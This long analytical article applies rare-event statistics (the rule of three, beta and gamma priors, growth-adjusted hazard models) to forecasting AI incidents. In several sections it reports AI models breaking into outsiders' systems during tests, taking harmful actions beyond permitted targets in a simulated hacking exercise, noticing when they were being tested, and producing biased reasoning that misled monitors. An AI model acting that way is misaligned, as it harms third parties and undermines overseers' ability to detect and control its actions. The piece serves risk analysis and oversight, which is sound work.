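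The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate, not a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues took up the problem after Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the probability that she had the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but the test had no known false positives. The rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 gave a probability of 1.8%, and a rate of zero gave 100%. Their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, combined the record with medical experts' advice and gave 5.3%.

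The bound made the illness look almost three times less likely than their best estimate did, even though it was meant to be the cautious choice. The same could happen with software that monitors AI agents. If a monitor has never raised a false alarm, staff who use the upper bound on its false-alarm rate in their calculations will underestimate the chance that its first alarm is real.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds also distorts the estimate, because the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level at which each bound was set. If a forecaster distinguishes five kinds of AI disaster, and none has occurred in n uses, each has a bound of 3/n, and adding them up gives 15/n for a disaster of any kind. But no disaster of any kind has occurred in those n uses, so the correct bound for the total is still 3/n. Dividing the danger into more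 categories would raise the sum further without any new evidence.

### Turning the bound into a forecast

Suppose the invented system has completed its first year with five billion uses and no incident, and its developer expects another five billion uses next year. If the incident rate is at the upper bound, the average number of incidents in the coming year is three, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−3), or 95%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, interpret the rule the same way, saying that after no adverse reactions among n patients, three among the next n would be quite possible.

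The lower end of the range stays at zero, because a system that can never cause an incident would also have had a year without one. At the rate stipulated for this system, one incident per hundred billion uses, the chance of an incident in the coming year is about 5%. Five billion uses without an incident are therefore compatible with an incident next year being almost certain, unlikely or impossible. Anyone who calls an incident inevitable or impossible must be relying on something besides this record.

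The 95% figure is also less informative than it looks, because the forecaster chose it before looking at any data. When the future exposure equals the past exposure, the highest chance of an incident that the bound permits always equals the confidence level. A 99% bound would permit a 99% chance of an incident in the coming year, and a 50% bound would permit a 50% chance.

A clean record is much more useful for forecasts that are short compared with the record. If an AI product has run for 100 weeks at a steady volume without an incident, the bound on the expected number of incidents next week is 0.03, so the chance of at least one is at most about 3%. For the next ten weeks, the chance is at most 26%. These bounds are reassuring only as long as the coming weeks resemble the previous hundred.

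### Copies of one model are not separate trials

The derivation multiplied 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the uses are independent. A reader of the proofreading post objected that typos may come in clusters, which would make a given number of clean pages weaker evidence than it seems. AI systems are an extreme case because every copy of a model has the same weights. If one copy has learned to respond recklessly to a certain kind of instruction, all the others have too.

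Imagine a developer with a million clean test runs, made up of 1,000 scenarios that each ran 1,000 times. If the runs were all independent, the upper bound would be 1 in 333,000. If every run of a scenario is bound to turn out the same way, the repeats add nothing, and the developer really has 1,000 trials and a bound of 3 in 1,000. Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for cases in between:

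effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of just 0.1, the million runs have an effective sample size of about 9,900, and the bound rises to about 1 in 3,300. Nobody can estimate r from a record without events, because all the outcomes are identical. The estimate has to come from related failures that have occurred, or from knowledge of how the tests were built.

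The effective sample is smaller still when the question is about the next model. Suppose a company has released three models, and each has served hundreds of millions of people without a disaster. For estimating the chance that the company's next model has a disastrous fault, this record is closer to three trials than to a billion. The shortcut fails for such a small number, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 63%. After ten models without a disaster, the bound would still be 26%. These figures are probably too high, because they leave out what developers learn about a model from testing it. But billions of uneventful conversations with old models lower them much less than the number of conversations suggests.

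### When the rate or the use changes

The rule of three still holds if the rate varied in the past. If each of n uses had its own probability of an incident, a record of zero incidents limits the sum of those probabilities to about 3, and so limits their average to about 3/n. A forecast becomes unreliable when it applies this average to a system with a different rate.

AI companies replace their models every few months, and the new ones can differ a lot. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of its attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the models said, correctly, that they thought the exercise was simulated. The newer models did better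 here, but a successor could just as well do worse. Clean runs by a model too weak to break into anything also give no evidence of how a more capable model would use that ability.

The mix of uses matters as much as the model. Suppose that 1% of a product's past use involved agents with access to other people's systems and the rest was conversation. A clean record of n uses gives an upper bound of 3/n overall, but the bound for agents alone is 300/n, because they account for only n/100 of those uses. If agents make up half of all use next year, the overall bound of 3/n will be far too low for that year.

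The record may not include the situation that matters. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Any number of ordinary exercises completed without incident would not have put a limit on what the models might do in that one.

### Incidents that nobody notices

A count of zero means that nobody recorded an incident. If each incident has a detection probability d, then recorded incidents occur at a rate of p × d per use, and it is this smaller rate that the clean record limits to 3/n. Dividing by d gives the bound on the true rate:

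p ≤ 3/(nd)

For example, after ten million uses with no recorded incident, the upper bound on the incident rate would be about 1 in 3.3 million uses if detection were perfect. If people notice only one incident in twenty (d = 0.05), the bound rises to about 1 in 167,000. As d approaches zero, the bound keeps rising until the record no longer rules out any incident rate.

Detection is likely to be best for the worst events. A loss of a billion dollars would almost certainly be noticed, though investigators might still blame it on a human hacker or a software fault. Small break-ins can go unnoticed. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had both missed the break-ins, but two cases are too few to estimate d precisely. By the same reasoning that gives the rule of three, two misses out of two are compatible with a detection probability as high as 78%, even if the cases were independent.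 In the Mythos 5 incident, PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but it took Anthropic's own review to connect the package with an AI model.

The detection probability can also be lower for misalignment than for ordinary faults. Anthropic found that its newer safeguards for blocking dangerous actions in products such as its coding tool would have stopped two of the three incidents from July. A model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, as Mythos 5's did in Anthropic's tests. A forecaster who measures d by planting obvious faults for a monitor to find will therefore overestimate d for misalignment.

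### A false zero in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's search of its test records shows how badly the rule of three can go wrong. Until 23 July 2026, the company knew of no case in which one of its models had broken into an outsider's systems during a test. If someone had assumed that the 141,006 runs it was about to search contained no such incidents, the rule would have given an upper bound of 3/141,006, or about 1 in 47,000 runs.

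The search found six runs in which a model had broken in, which is a rate of about 1 in 23,500. The true frequency in those very runs was twice what the forecaster would have called the upper bound. (The rate of separate incidents, as opposed to affected runs, equals the bound only by coincidence.)

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the zero count. If the runs had been independent and someone had checked each one, a rate of 1 in 23,500 would have left all 141,006 clean only 0.25% of the time. The count was zero because nobody was looking for incidents. With a detection probability close to zero, the corrected formula would have given no useful bound. Even a forecaster who generously assumed that half of all incidents come to light would have calculated an upper bound barely as high as the rate the search found.

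The six runs were not independent either. Four of them hit the same company, because the test had given that company's name to its fictional target. A run of this flawed test was much more likely to end in a break-in than a run chosen at random. All the incidents came from one contractor's tests, so the sample size for estimating how often a test environment leaks is closer to the number of separately built environments than to the number of runs.

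Even after the search, the count of exposure was incomplete. The January incident brought the number of affected runs to seven, but it was not among the original 141,006 runs. Adding it to the numerator alone, without the whole set of runs it came from in the denominator, would give a rate that doesn't describe any actual set of runs.

### Disasters that leave no one to count them

The most extreme case of missing records is an event that kills everyone who could have recorded it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people will underestimate the risk of such events, because any history they can look back on is one that somebody survived. In the paper's example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. People alive afterwards have only a one in eleven chance of finding an eruption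 in their past, so they would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. For an event that nobody could survive, the paper concludes that the historical record deserves no confidence. The main objection, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), is that survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and that this cancels the bias. A Martian historian, whose existence didn't depend on what happened on Earth, would have the same evidence about eruptions as we do and should draw the same conclusion. Thomas's argument seems stronger, although it depends on a disputed view of what people can learn from their own existence. On that view, a long history without extinction is evidence against a high extinction rate, just as a long run of tails is evidence against a coin having a high chance of heads. For AI, the dispute matters only for the most severe incidents, since a billion-dollar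 loss would leave plenty of people to record it.

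## What should be assumed before the evidence comes in?

The upper bound from a clean record leaves every lower rate possible. To get a single probability, a forecaster has to choose a prior, which assigns a weight to each of those rates. The alternative is to give a range, as Coolen (2006) does with lower and upper estimates of the failure rate. After zero failures, the lower estimate is zero. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, looked for a solution in classical statistics, which doesn't use priors, and found none acceptable.

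### Beta and gamma priors

When incidents are counted per trial, such as per test run, statisticians usually choose a beta distribution as the prior. Its density at each possible chance p of an incident is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

A forecaster with a Beta(a, b) prior reasons roughly as if a incidents and b uneventful trials had already happened. After n more trials without an incident, b becomes b + n while a stays the same, and the chance of an incident in the next trial is a/(a + b + n).

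Several versions are meant to represent ignorance. In 1774 Laplace chose the uniform prior, with a = b = 1, which makes every p equally likely. It leads to his rule of succession, which gives the chance of an incident in the next trial after n clean ones as 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 0.5 and gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. A near-zero prior, with a and b both close to 0, puts almost all its weight near those two values. After ten clean trials, the chance of an incident in the next one is 8.3% with the uniform prior, 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior and 0.1% with a = b = 0.01.

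For incidents that arrive at some rate λ per unit of exposure, the usual choice is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ). Here a is the shape, which again acts like a number of earlier events, and b is the amount of exposure in which they supposedly occurred. If b is negligible compared with the n units of exposure in the record, the average rate after a clean record is a/n. To get a forecast, take the chance of no event in the next m units at a known rate, exp(−λm), and average it over the updated gamma distribution. This gives

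P(at least one event in the next m) = 1 − (n/(n + m))^a

| Prior | Shape a | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of an event in the next n/10 uses | Chance of an event in the next n uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1 | 3.0/n | 9% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 1.9/n | 5% | 29% |
| Near-zero | 0.1 | 0.6/n | 1% | 7% |

No misaligned AI system is known to have caused a loss of a billion dollars. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that record is four years long. If every year carried the same risk, the choice of a alone would change the chance of such a loss in the coming year from 20% with a = 1 to 11% with a = 0.5 and 2% with a = 0.1.

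### Why the choice matters most at zero

With r events in the record, the average rate becomes (a + r)/n. After ten events, the estimates for a = 1 and a = 0.1 are 11/n and 10.1/n, which differ by 9%, but after zero events they differ by a factor of ten. More data without events doesn't change that ratio, because a larger n shrinks both estimates in the same proportion.

Statisticians don't agree on a default either. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) favour the uniform prior. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, they found that it and one by Zellner are the only common uninformative priors that reproduce the rule of three. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes a = 1/3, because the true rate is then about equally likely to be above or below the observed frequency. But this property fails when no events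 have been observed, since a rate can't be below zero.

Laplace's rule also requires dividing time into trials, and there is no natural way to do so. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a seismologist treats the decade as one trial, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who counts ten one-year trials gets 48%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors, with the first assuming a 50% chance of an earthquake per decade and the second 91%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which is the result of the gamma formula with a = 1. Sevilla and Erdil recommend that formula, but warn that it is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

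Some methods don't use a prior. In *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, Quigley and Revie (2011) use a minimax rule, which picks the estimate whose worst possible error is smallest. They apply it to the chance that a second sample of the same size will contain no more events than the first. After zero events, this gives an estimate of about 1/(2.5n), or 0.24% for the 167 patients who received the new contrast agent. They consider three standard approaches to zero-event data "unduly pessimistic". Still, a gamma prior with a = 0.4 gives the same average rate, so using their rule means choosing which error to minimise instead of choosing a prior. When Bailey (1997) compared five such methods in *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data*, their answers varied by a factor of about eight.

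### Candid or conservative?

Winkler and colleagues argue that a prior should not try to represent ignorance. A uniform or Jeffreys prior is as implausible for the contrast agent as for AI disasters, because it gives even odds that the agent harms most patients. They prefer to ask people for an average rate and a level the rate is unlikely to exceed, then fit a beta distribution to the answers.

Winkler and colleagues' prior for the contrast agent has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96, which is like having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. The 167 cases without a reaction lower the average estimated risk from 0.15% to 0.022% and give a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. When they kept the prior average but varied the prior's strength from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, the bound never exceeded 0.4%.

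A sevenfold drop is a large change to infer from 167 patients, and it happens because a is so small. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 has half its weight on risks below about 1.4 in a billion. Adopting it means accepting an even chance that the new agent is at least a million times safer than the old one. With the same average but a = 1, the estimate after 167 patients would have been 0.12%, more than five times as high. Two answers are enough to determine the curve, but the people who gave them may never have considered what else it implies, so anyone who fits a prior this way to forecast AI incidents should check the rest of the curve too.

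For Casey's screening test, Winkler and colleagues started with a = 1 and b = 999, as if one healthy baby in 1,000 had already received a false positive. The disorder affects about one newborn in 250,000, and the test catches nearly all cases. Among seven million newborns there would be about 28 true positives and, at their estimated rate, 500 false ones. The rule-of-three bound implies about 1,600 false positives, so it made the illness look much less likely after a positive test. They conclude that it is better to be candid than conservative, and advise analysts to use everything they know in the prior and report the whole range of uncertainty rather than a worst case.

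Some safety engineers still want a worst case, because an assessor may be unable to defend a complete prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, look for the worst forecast among a collection of possible inferences. An assessor might state only 90% confidence that software fails less than once in 10,000 runs, then use the prior that gives the worst result while still fitting that belief. This suits a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to license, but it is less suitable for forecasting, where an estimate that is always too high is badly calibrated.

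According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), confidence in a worst-case assessment can fall as failure-free runs accumulate if the assessor begins with weak evidence and allows for related tests. A long run of successes might mean that the software is reliable or that the tests are too alike to expose its faults. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found in a nuclear-plant example that assuming independence can make the assessment extremely optimistic. That assumption is even harder to defend for copies of one AI model.

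### Can the rate be exactly zero?

Under all the beta and gamma priors above, the chance of at least one incident approaches 100% as future use grows without limit, however long the clean record. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the nineteenth-century mathematician De Morgan on this feature of Laplace's rule. If 100 cases have all turned out one way, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all turning out the same way. Anyone who starts from such a prior has therefore assumed that an incident will eventually happen, and can't present this as a finding from the evidence.

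In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a way out. Give half the weight to a rate of exactly zero, meaning that the event never happens, and spread the other half uniformly over all the possible rates. If the rate is zero, n clean trials are certain. Under the uniform half, their probability is only 1/(n + 1). A clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "never" by n + 1, and its probability rises from one half to

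(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 10 clean trials this is 92%, and after 99 it is 99%. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, discuss priors of this kind for certifying software, drugs and autonomous systems. Reports that software had caused two Boeing 737 Max accidents prompted their paper. Laplace's prior is an odd choice for certification because, under it, no amount of successful testing could make it probable that a product will never fail.

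But Haldane's answer depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose an AI service has run for ten years without a disaster. The probability of "never" rises to 92% if each year is a trial, but to 99.9999% if each request is a trial and the service has handled a million of them. The uniform half of the prior causes the problem. When applied to single requests, it predicts disasters so often that an afternoon of normal use without one would refute it. "Never" then looks almost certain because the prior includes only that implausible alternative.

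Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version with a more sensible competing hypothesis. In that version, n clean requests multiply the odds of "never" by n/α + 1, where a larger α means lower competing rates. If the average competing rate is about one in a million, α is about a million, and a million clean requests only double the odds, raising the probability of "never" from 50% to 67%.

For some systems, a failure rate of zero is a reasonable possibility. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the record of similar earlier systems to support a probability that a piece of software has no faults. A short program with one fixed job can be correct. The claim that no misaligned AI will ever cause a billion-dollar loss is much broader, because it covers every system anyone will build, including ones far more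 capable than those in the record. The break-ins of 2026 also showed that misaligned behaviour can get out of the laboratory. A forecaster could still give "never" some probability, for example because developers' defences might improve faster than the danger grows, but four years without such a loss are poor grounds for raising that probability much.

### Davidson's priors for AI timelines

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of another unprecedented event, the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failed attempts. Given those failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by 2036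 at 20%. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If the trials are months instead of years, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson kept the structure of the rule and made four of its inputs adjustable. One is the date from which to count failures, and another is what counts as a trial. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial, before any failures. The last input, the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate, with a smaller number making it fall faster. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success in the next trial is

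1/(N + n/v)

Davidson's central choice for yearly trials was N = 300 with v = 1. After 64 failures, the annual chance is 1 in 364, slightly lower than at the start, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Counting trials by growth in research effort instead of by years raised this to 8%, and counting them by growth in computing power raised it to 15%. A weighted average that also included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible gave 8%. Other choices that Davidson found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

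The first-trial probability had the largest effect. To choose it, Davidson considered how often comparable efforts had succeeded, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Changing the trials from years to months makes almost no difference, because the probability is chosen to be reasonable over decades. Davidson also checked the prior by looking at how much past failure would raise the probability that AGI is impossible. If that probability starts at 20%, 64 years of failure raise it to 23% when the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, but to 67% when it is 1 in 10. Davidson took such large increases as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1 in 20.

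A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, called the approach useless, arguing that AGI research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. The framework amounts to a distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take, and a forecaster can adopt that distribution without believing in literal trials. This seems right, but the forecast then depends entirely on its inputs, and Davidson describes the reasoning behind the first-trial probability as "fairly weak".

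Davidson also lists evidence that the framework leaves out, above all how close existing systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term probabilities too high. Given the rapid progress since then, it now more likely makes them too low. Davidson intended the prior, which ignores most of the available evidence, only as a starting point, and it can go out of date quickly.

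### What could support a prior for misalignment?

Davidson's inputs carry over to AI incidents, except that the success rate of ambitious research projects is the wrong guide. Researchers are trying to achieve AGI, whereas developers are trying to prevent incidents. The count of years without an incident should also leave out years in which one was impossible, since they are no evidence about its rate now. The programs of the 1950s could not have caused a billion-dollar loss however misaligned they were, yet counting from 1956 makes the record without such a loss 70 years long and, with a = 1, lowers the chance for the coming year from 20% to 1.4%.

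Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describe two ways besides judgement for engineers to get an informed prior. One is to use data from similar equipment. Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007), in *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*, pooled data on rare railway events to estimate a prior. An AI company could do the same with its own models. If it knew how often each of twenty earlier models took unauthorised actions in tests, the distribution of those rates would be a reasonable prior for the next model. This works for minor incidents, which have happened often enough to count, but not for billion-dollar losses, because all twenty models would have a count of zero.

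The other way is to break the event into steps that have their own data. For a billion-dollar loss, a forecaster could estimate how many separate times a year AI agents break into outside systems, and what fraction of those break-ins would do a billion dollars of damage before anyone stopped them. Since 2026 there has been some evidence on the number of break-ins, although much of it comes from one contractor's tests. There is almost no evidence on what fraction would do that much damage.

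With invented numbers, five break-ins a year and a fraction of 1 in 250 give an average of 2% a year, which is the average of a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 50 years. After four years without such a loss, the chance for the coming year falls only from 2.0% to 1.8%, so the forecast still depends almost entirely on the assumed 1 in 250. Someone who thinks the fraction is 1 in 25 would start with b = 5 years and a 17% chance in the first year, and the same record would lower that to 10%. The four years lower the pessimist's forecast much more than the optimist's, but the two forecasts still differ by more than a factor of five. The two would have to argue about the fraction itself to narrow that gap.

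## How does the chance change as AI use grows?

The 20% chance of a billion-dollar loss in the coming year came from giving equal weight to four years without one. But people used AI far more in 2026 than in 2023, so the fourth year without such a loss is stronger evidence than the first, and the fifth year will bring more opportunities for a loss than any year before it. To account for this, a forecaster has to split the hazard rate back into the per-use rate and the deployment volume, and let both change.

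### A hazard rate with two moving parts

If p(t) is the per-use rate at time t and V(t) is the volume, the hazard rate is p(t) × V(t). Statisticians model such events as a non-homogeneous Poisson process. In this model every short slice of time has its own small chance of an event, regardless of what happened in the other slices, and that chance may rise or fall over time. The chance of at least one event between now and time T is

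P(event by T) = 1 − exp(−∫ p(t) × V(t) dt)

where the integral runs from now until T. This is the earlier formula for a changing hazard, with the cumulative hazard H written in terms of use.

If AI use doubles every year while the incident rate per use halves, the hazard rate stays level. Anyone who assigns the same risk to every year, as in the 20% forecast, assumes that AI becomes safer per use exactly as fast as its use grows.

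Suppose use starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every year. The first four years contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, so the fourth year accounts for 8 of the 15 units, or 53% of all use so far. After ten years, the latest year would account for 512 of 1,023 units, or about 50%. The next year always adds one unit more than all previous years combined.

Growth in use makes a clean record much less reassuring. With a gamma prior of shape 1 and a constant per-use rate, the chance of an event during the next doubling of use is about 50%. If that period passes without an event, the estimated per-use rate halves, but the volume of use has doubled, so the chance for the following period is again 50%. The forecast would stay the same after every period without an event for as long as use kept doubling.

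### How fast is use growing?

The number of people using AI is growing by roughly half each year. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and the company now reports 1.2 billion. That total may be too high because people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly users of Google's Gemini app rose 54% over the year to October 2026.

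The amount of text that models process is growing much faster. Companies measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Outside developers building on Google's models used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. Pichai (2026) put the figure at 16 billion in the spring of 2026 and about 22 billion by July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Rijo reports nearly 32 billion for the third quarter, which is 4.6 times as much as a year earlier, or a doubling about every five and a half months.

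Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that monthly tokens across all of Google's products rose from 9.7 trillion in 2024 to roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Growth slowed from nearly fiftyfold in the first year to about sevenfold in the second. Google (2025) reported 1.3 quadrillion a month in the autumn of 2025, and growth since then has been close to the pace of the developer figures. It may slow further, since Pichai described Google in July as still "supply constrained".

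Agents are spreading faster still, though from a small base. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users and that its weekly token use had grown fivefold since early February. By 2 June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, a fifth of them "knowledge workers", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026).

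A forecaster who counts users will therefore project far slower growth than one who counts tokens. User counts don't reflect how each person's use deepens. CTV News reported that when OpenAI announced it had passed a billion active users, it said people "use it more deeply" as they gain confidence. Token counts probably overstate the growth in opportunities to do harm, because a model that reasons longer before answering the same question uses more tokens without getting many more such opportunities.

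### What to count

A good unit of exposure has about the same chance of an incident even when the mix of uses changes. The best unit depends on the event. Chats are a sensible unit for a death to which a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users contributed, because the danger lies in conversation. But a chat that returns only text can't break into a server, so a billion more such chats add little exposure to break-ins.

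Agent-hours are a better measure of use for estimating break-ins. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If five million Codex users did the same, they would add 100 million hours a week. By the rule of three, one such week without a break-in would put the upper bound on the break-in rate at 3 per 100 million hours, assuming someone would have noticed a break-in.

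That bound would mostly describe supervised work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. If irreversible actions are equally common among agents with and without safeguards, about one call in 600 is both irreversible and made by an agent without safeguards.

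Ordinary sessions are also short. Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops, and at the start of 2026 only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The shortest of Anthropic's break-in runs took around 10 hours. So the most useful unit to count for break-ins is a long run in which the agent has real permissions and weak safeguards.

Anthropic's figures show how much this choice matters. Its first search found about 1 break-in run in 23,500. Seven runs in the roughly 481 million transcripts scanned later come to about 1 in 69 million, a rate about 2,900 times lower. For a million more runs, the expected number of break-in runs is about 43 at the higher rate and 0.015 at the lower one. The higher rate is appropriate if the new runs are hacking tests that might reach the internet, and the lower one if they are the same broad mixture that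 Anthropic scanned.

An even narrower unit gives a far higher rate. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in roughly 80% of its attempts at the simulated exercise that Anthropic built after the break-ins. Almost all the uncertainty then moves from the per-use rate to the volume, because the forecaster has to estimate how often agents will be in that situation with nothing to stop them.

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months, according to IT Brief UK. None set off an alert at the highest severity level, and about 1,000 set off moderate ones, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the upper bound on the rate of top-level alerts is about 1 in 7 million runs. This bound doesn't apply to hacking tests, which are a different kind of run.

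When the kinds of use differ this much, estimating a hazard for each and adding them up is safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chats contribute a hazard of 0.1% a year and agent runs contribute 1%. If chats grow by 50% a year and agent runs quadruple each year, then after three years chats contribute about 0.3% a year and agent runs 64%. Applying the growth in chats to the total would give only 3.7%.

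### Four clean years and three trends

No misaligned AI system has yet caused a billion-dollar loss, so that event can serve as an example. The example assumes that the volume of AI use has doubled every year since the end of 2022 and will keep doubling, a rate between the growth in users and the growth in tokens. The prior has shape 1 and adds negligible exposure.

A forecaster can allow for a changing per-use rate by weighting each year's use by that year's rate relative to the first year's. If the rate halves every year, for example, the 8 units of use in the fourth year carry as much risk as 1 unit did in the first. If n is the weighted exposure so far and m is the weighted exposure to come, the predictive formula with shape 1 simplifies to m/(n + m).

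| Per-use rate | Past four years (n) | Next three years (m) | Chance in the next three years | Chance of ever happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 | 16 + 32 + 64 = 112 | 112/127 = 88% | 100% |
| Halves every year | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3/7 = 43% | 100% |
| Falls fourfold every year | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 | 0.063 + 0.031 + 0.016 = 0.109 | 0.109/1.984 = about 6% | 0.125/2 = about 6% |

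The last column assumes that each trend continues forever. If the rate falls fourfold every year, future weighted exposure totals only 0.125 units, however long AI remains in use, because each year adds half as much as the one before. On that assumption, more than 90% of the danger has already passed, and most of the remaining chance falls within the next three years.

The trend matters more here than the choice between the standard priors. With the Jeffreys shape of 0.5, the three-year chances under the three trends are 66%, 24% and 3%. The assumed growth in volume also has a large effect. At a constant per-use rate, the three-year chance is 75% if volume grows by half each year and 98% if it quadruples each year. If volume quadruples, the per-use rate has to fall by three quarters each year to keep the chance at 43%.

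Four years without a loss can't show which row is right, because the record is zero losses in every row. Evidence about the trend has to come from smaller failures and from changes in how people build and use AI.

### What lowers the per-use rate

Engineers have long studied how products become more reliable as testers find faults and designers fix them. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric plotted the failures of several machines under development against their total running time, both on logarithmic scales, and found that the failure rate fell along a nearly straight line. A decade later Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, turned this pattern into a non-homogeneous Poisson process, now called the Crow-AMSAA model. The expected number of failures by the time total exposure reaches T is

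N(T) = k × T^β

where k is a constant that sets the scale. If β is 1, nothing is improving. If β is below 1, failures become rarer per unit of use, and values of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 are typical of development programmes.

With β = 0.5, each doubling of total exposure cuts the per-use rate by only 29%, so if use doubles every year, the hazard rate still rises by about 41% a year. In the billion-dollar case, going from 15 to 127 units of use would multiply the expected number of losses by 2.9, and the chance of a first loss within three years would be 66%. Ordinary learning from failures is too slow to keep the hazard rate level while exposure keeps doubling, so a forecaster who expects the hazard to fall needs a reason to think AI developers will do much better than Duane's engineers.

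AI developers may be able to lower the rate faster than the engineers, who had to redesign a machine part by part. Replacing a model or adding a safeguard can change the rate immediately. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its break-ins, and that a filter for hacking requests in its later model Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents. In the simulated exercise, the rate fell from 80% for Mythos 5 to 30% for two newer models, a larger drop in a single step than the table's yearly halving.

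There are reasons for caution, though, besides the newer models recognising the exercise as a simulation. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it found that more alignment training reduced it. The Crow-AMSAA model assumes that engineers remove faults after finding them, but it's hard to be sure a fault is gone without knowing its cause. It also assumes that engineers have failures to learn from. Developers have no billion-dollar losses to study, so they have to learn from break-ins, and fixes for break-ins may leave other routes to such a loss open.

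Companies can also do less of their riskiest work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found runs that might have reached the internet. The pause cut the hazard from those tests to zero while it lasted, but it did not make the models any safer.

Better monitoring makes the trend harder to measure. When a company starts looking for incidents, it records more of them even if fewer are happening. A Duane plot of recorded break-ins from 2026 would bend upwards in July and August, when companies began searching seriously, and a forecaster could mistake the bend for a rising per-use rate.

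### What raises it

Longer work without supervision is the most visible pressure in the other direction. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code stretch rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious projects were partly responsible. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, the per-use rate could rise without any new model, as users give existing models more autonomy.

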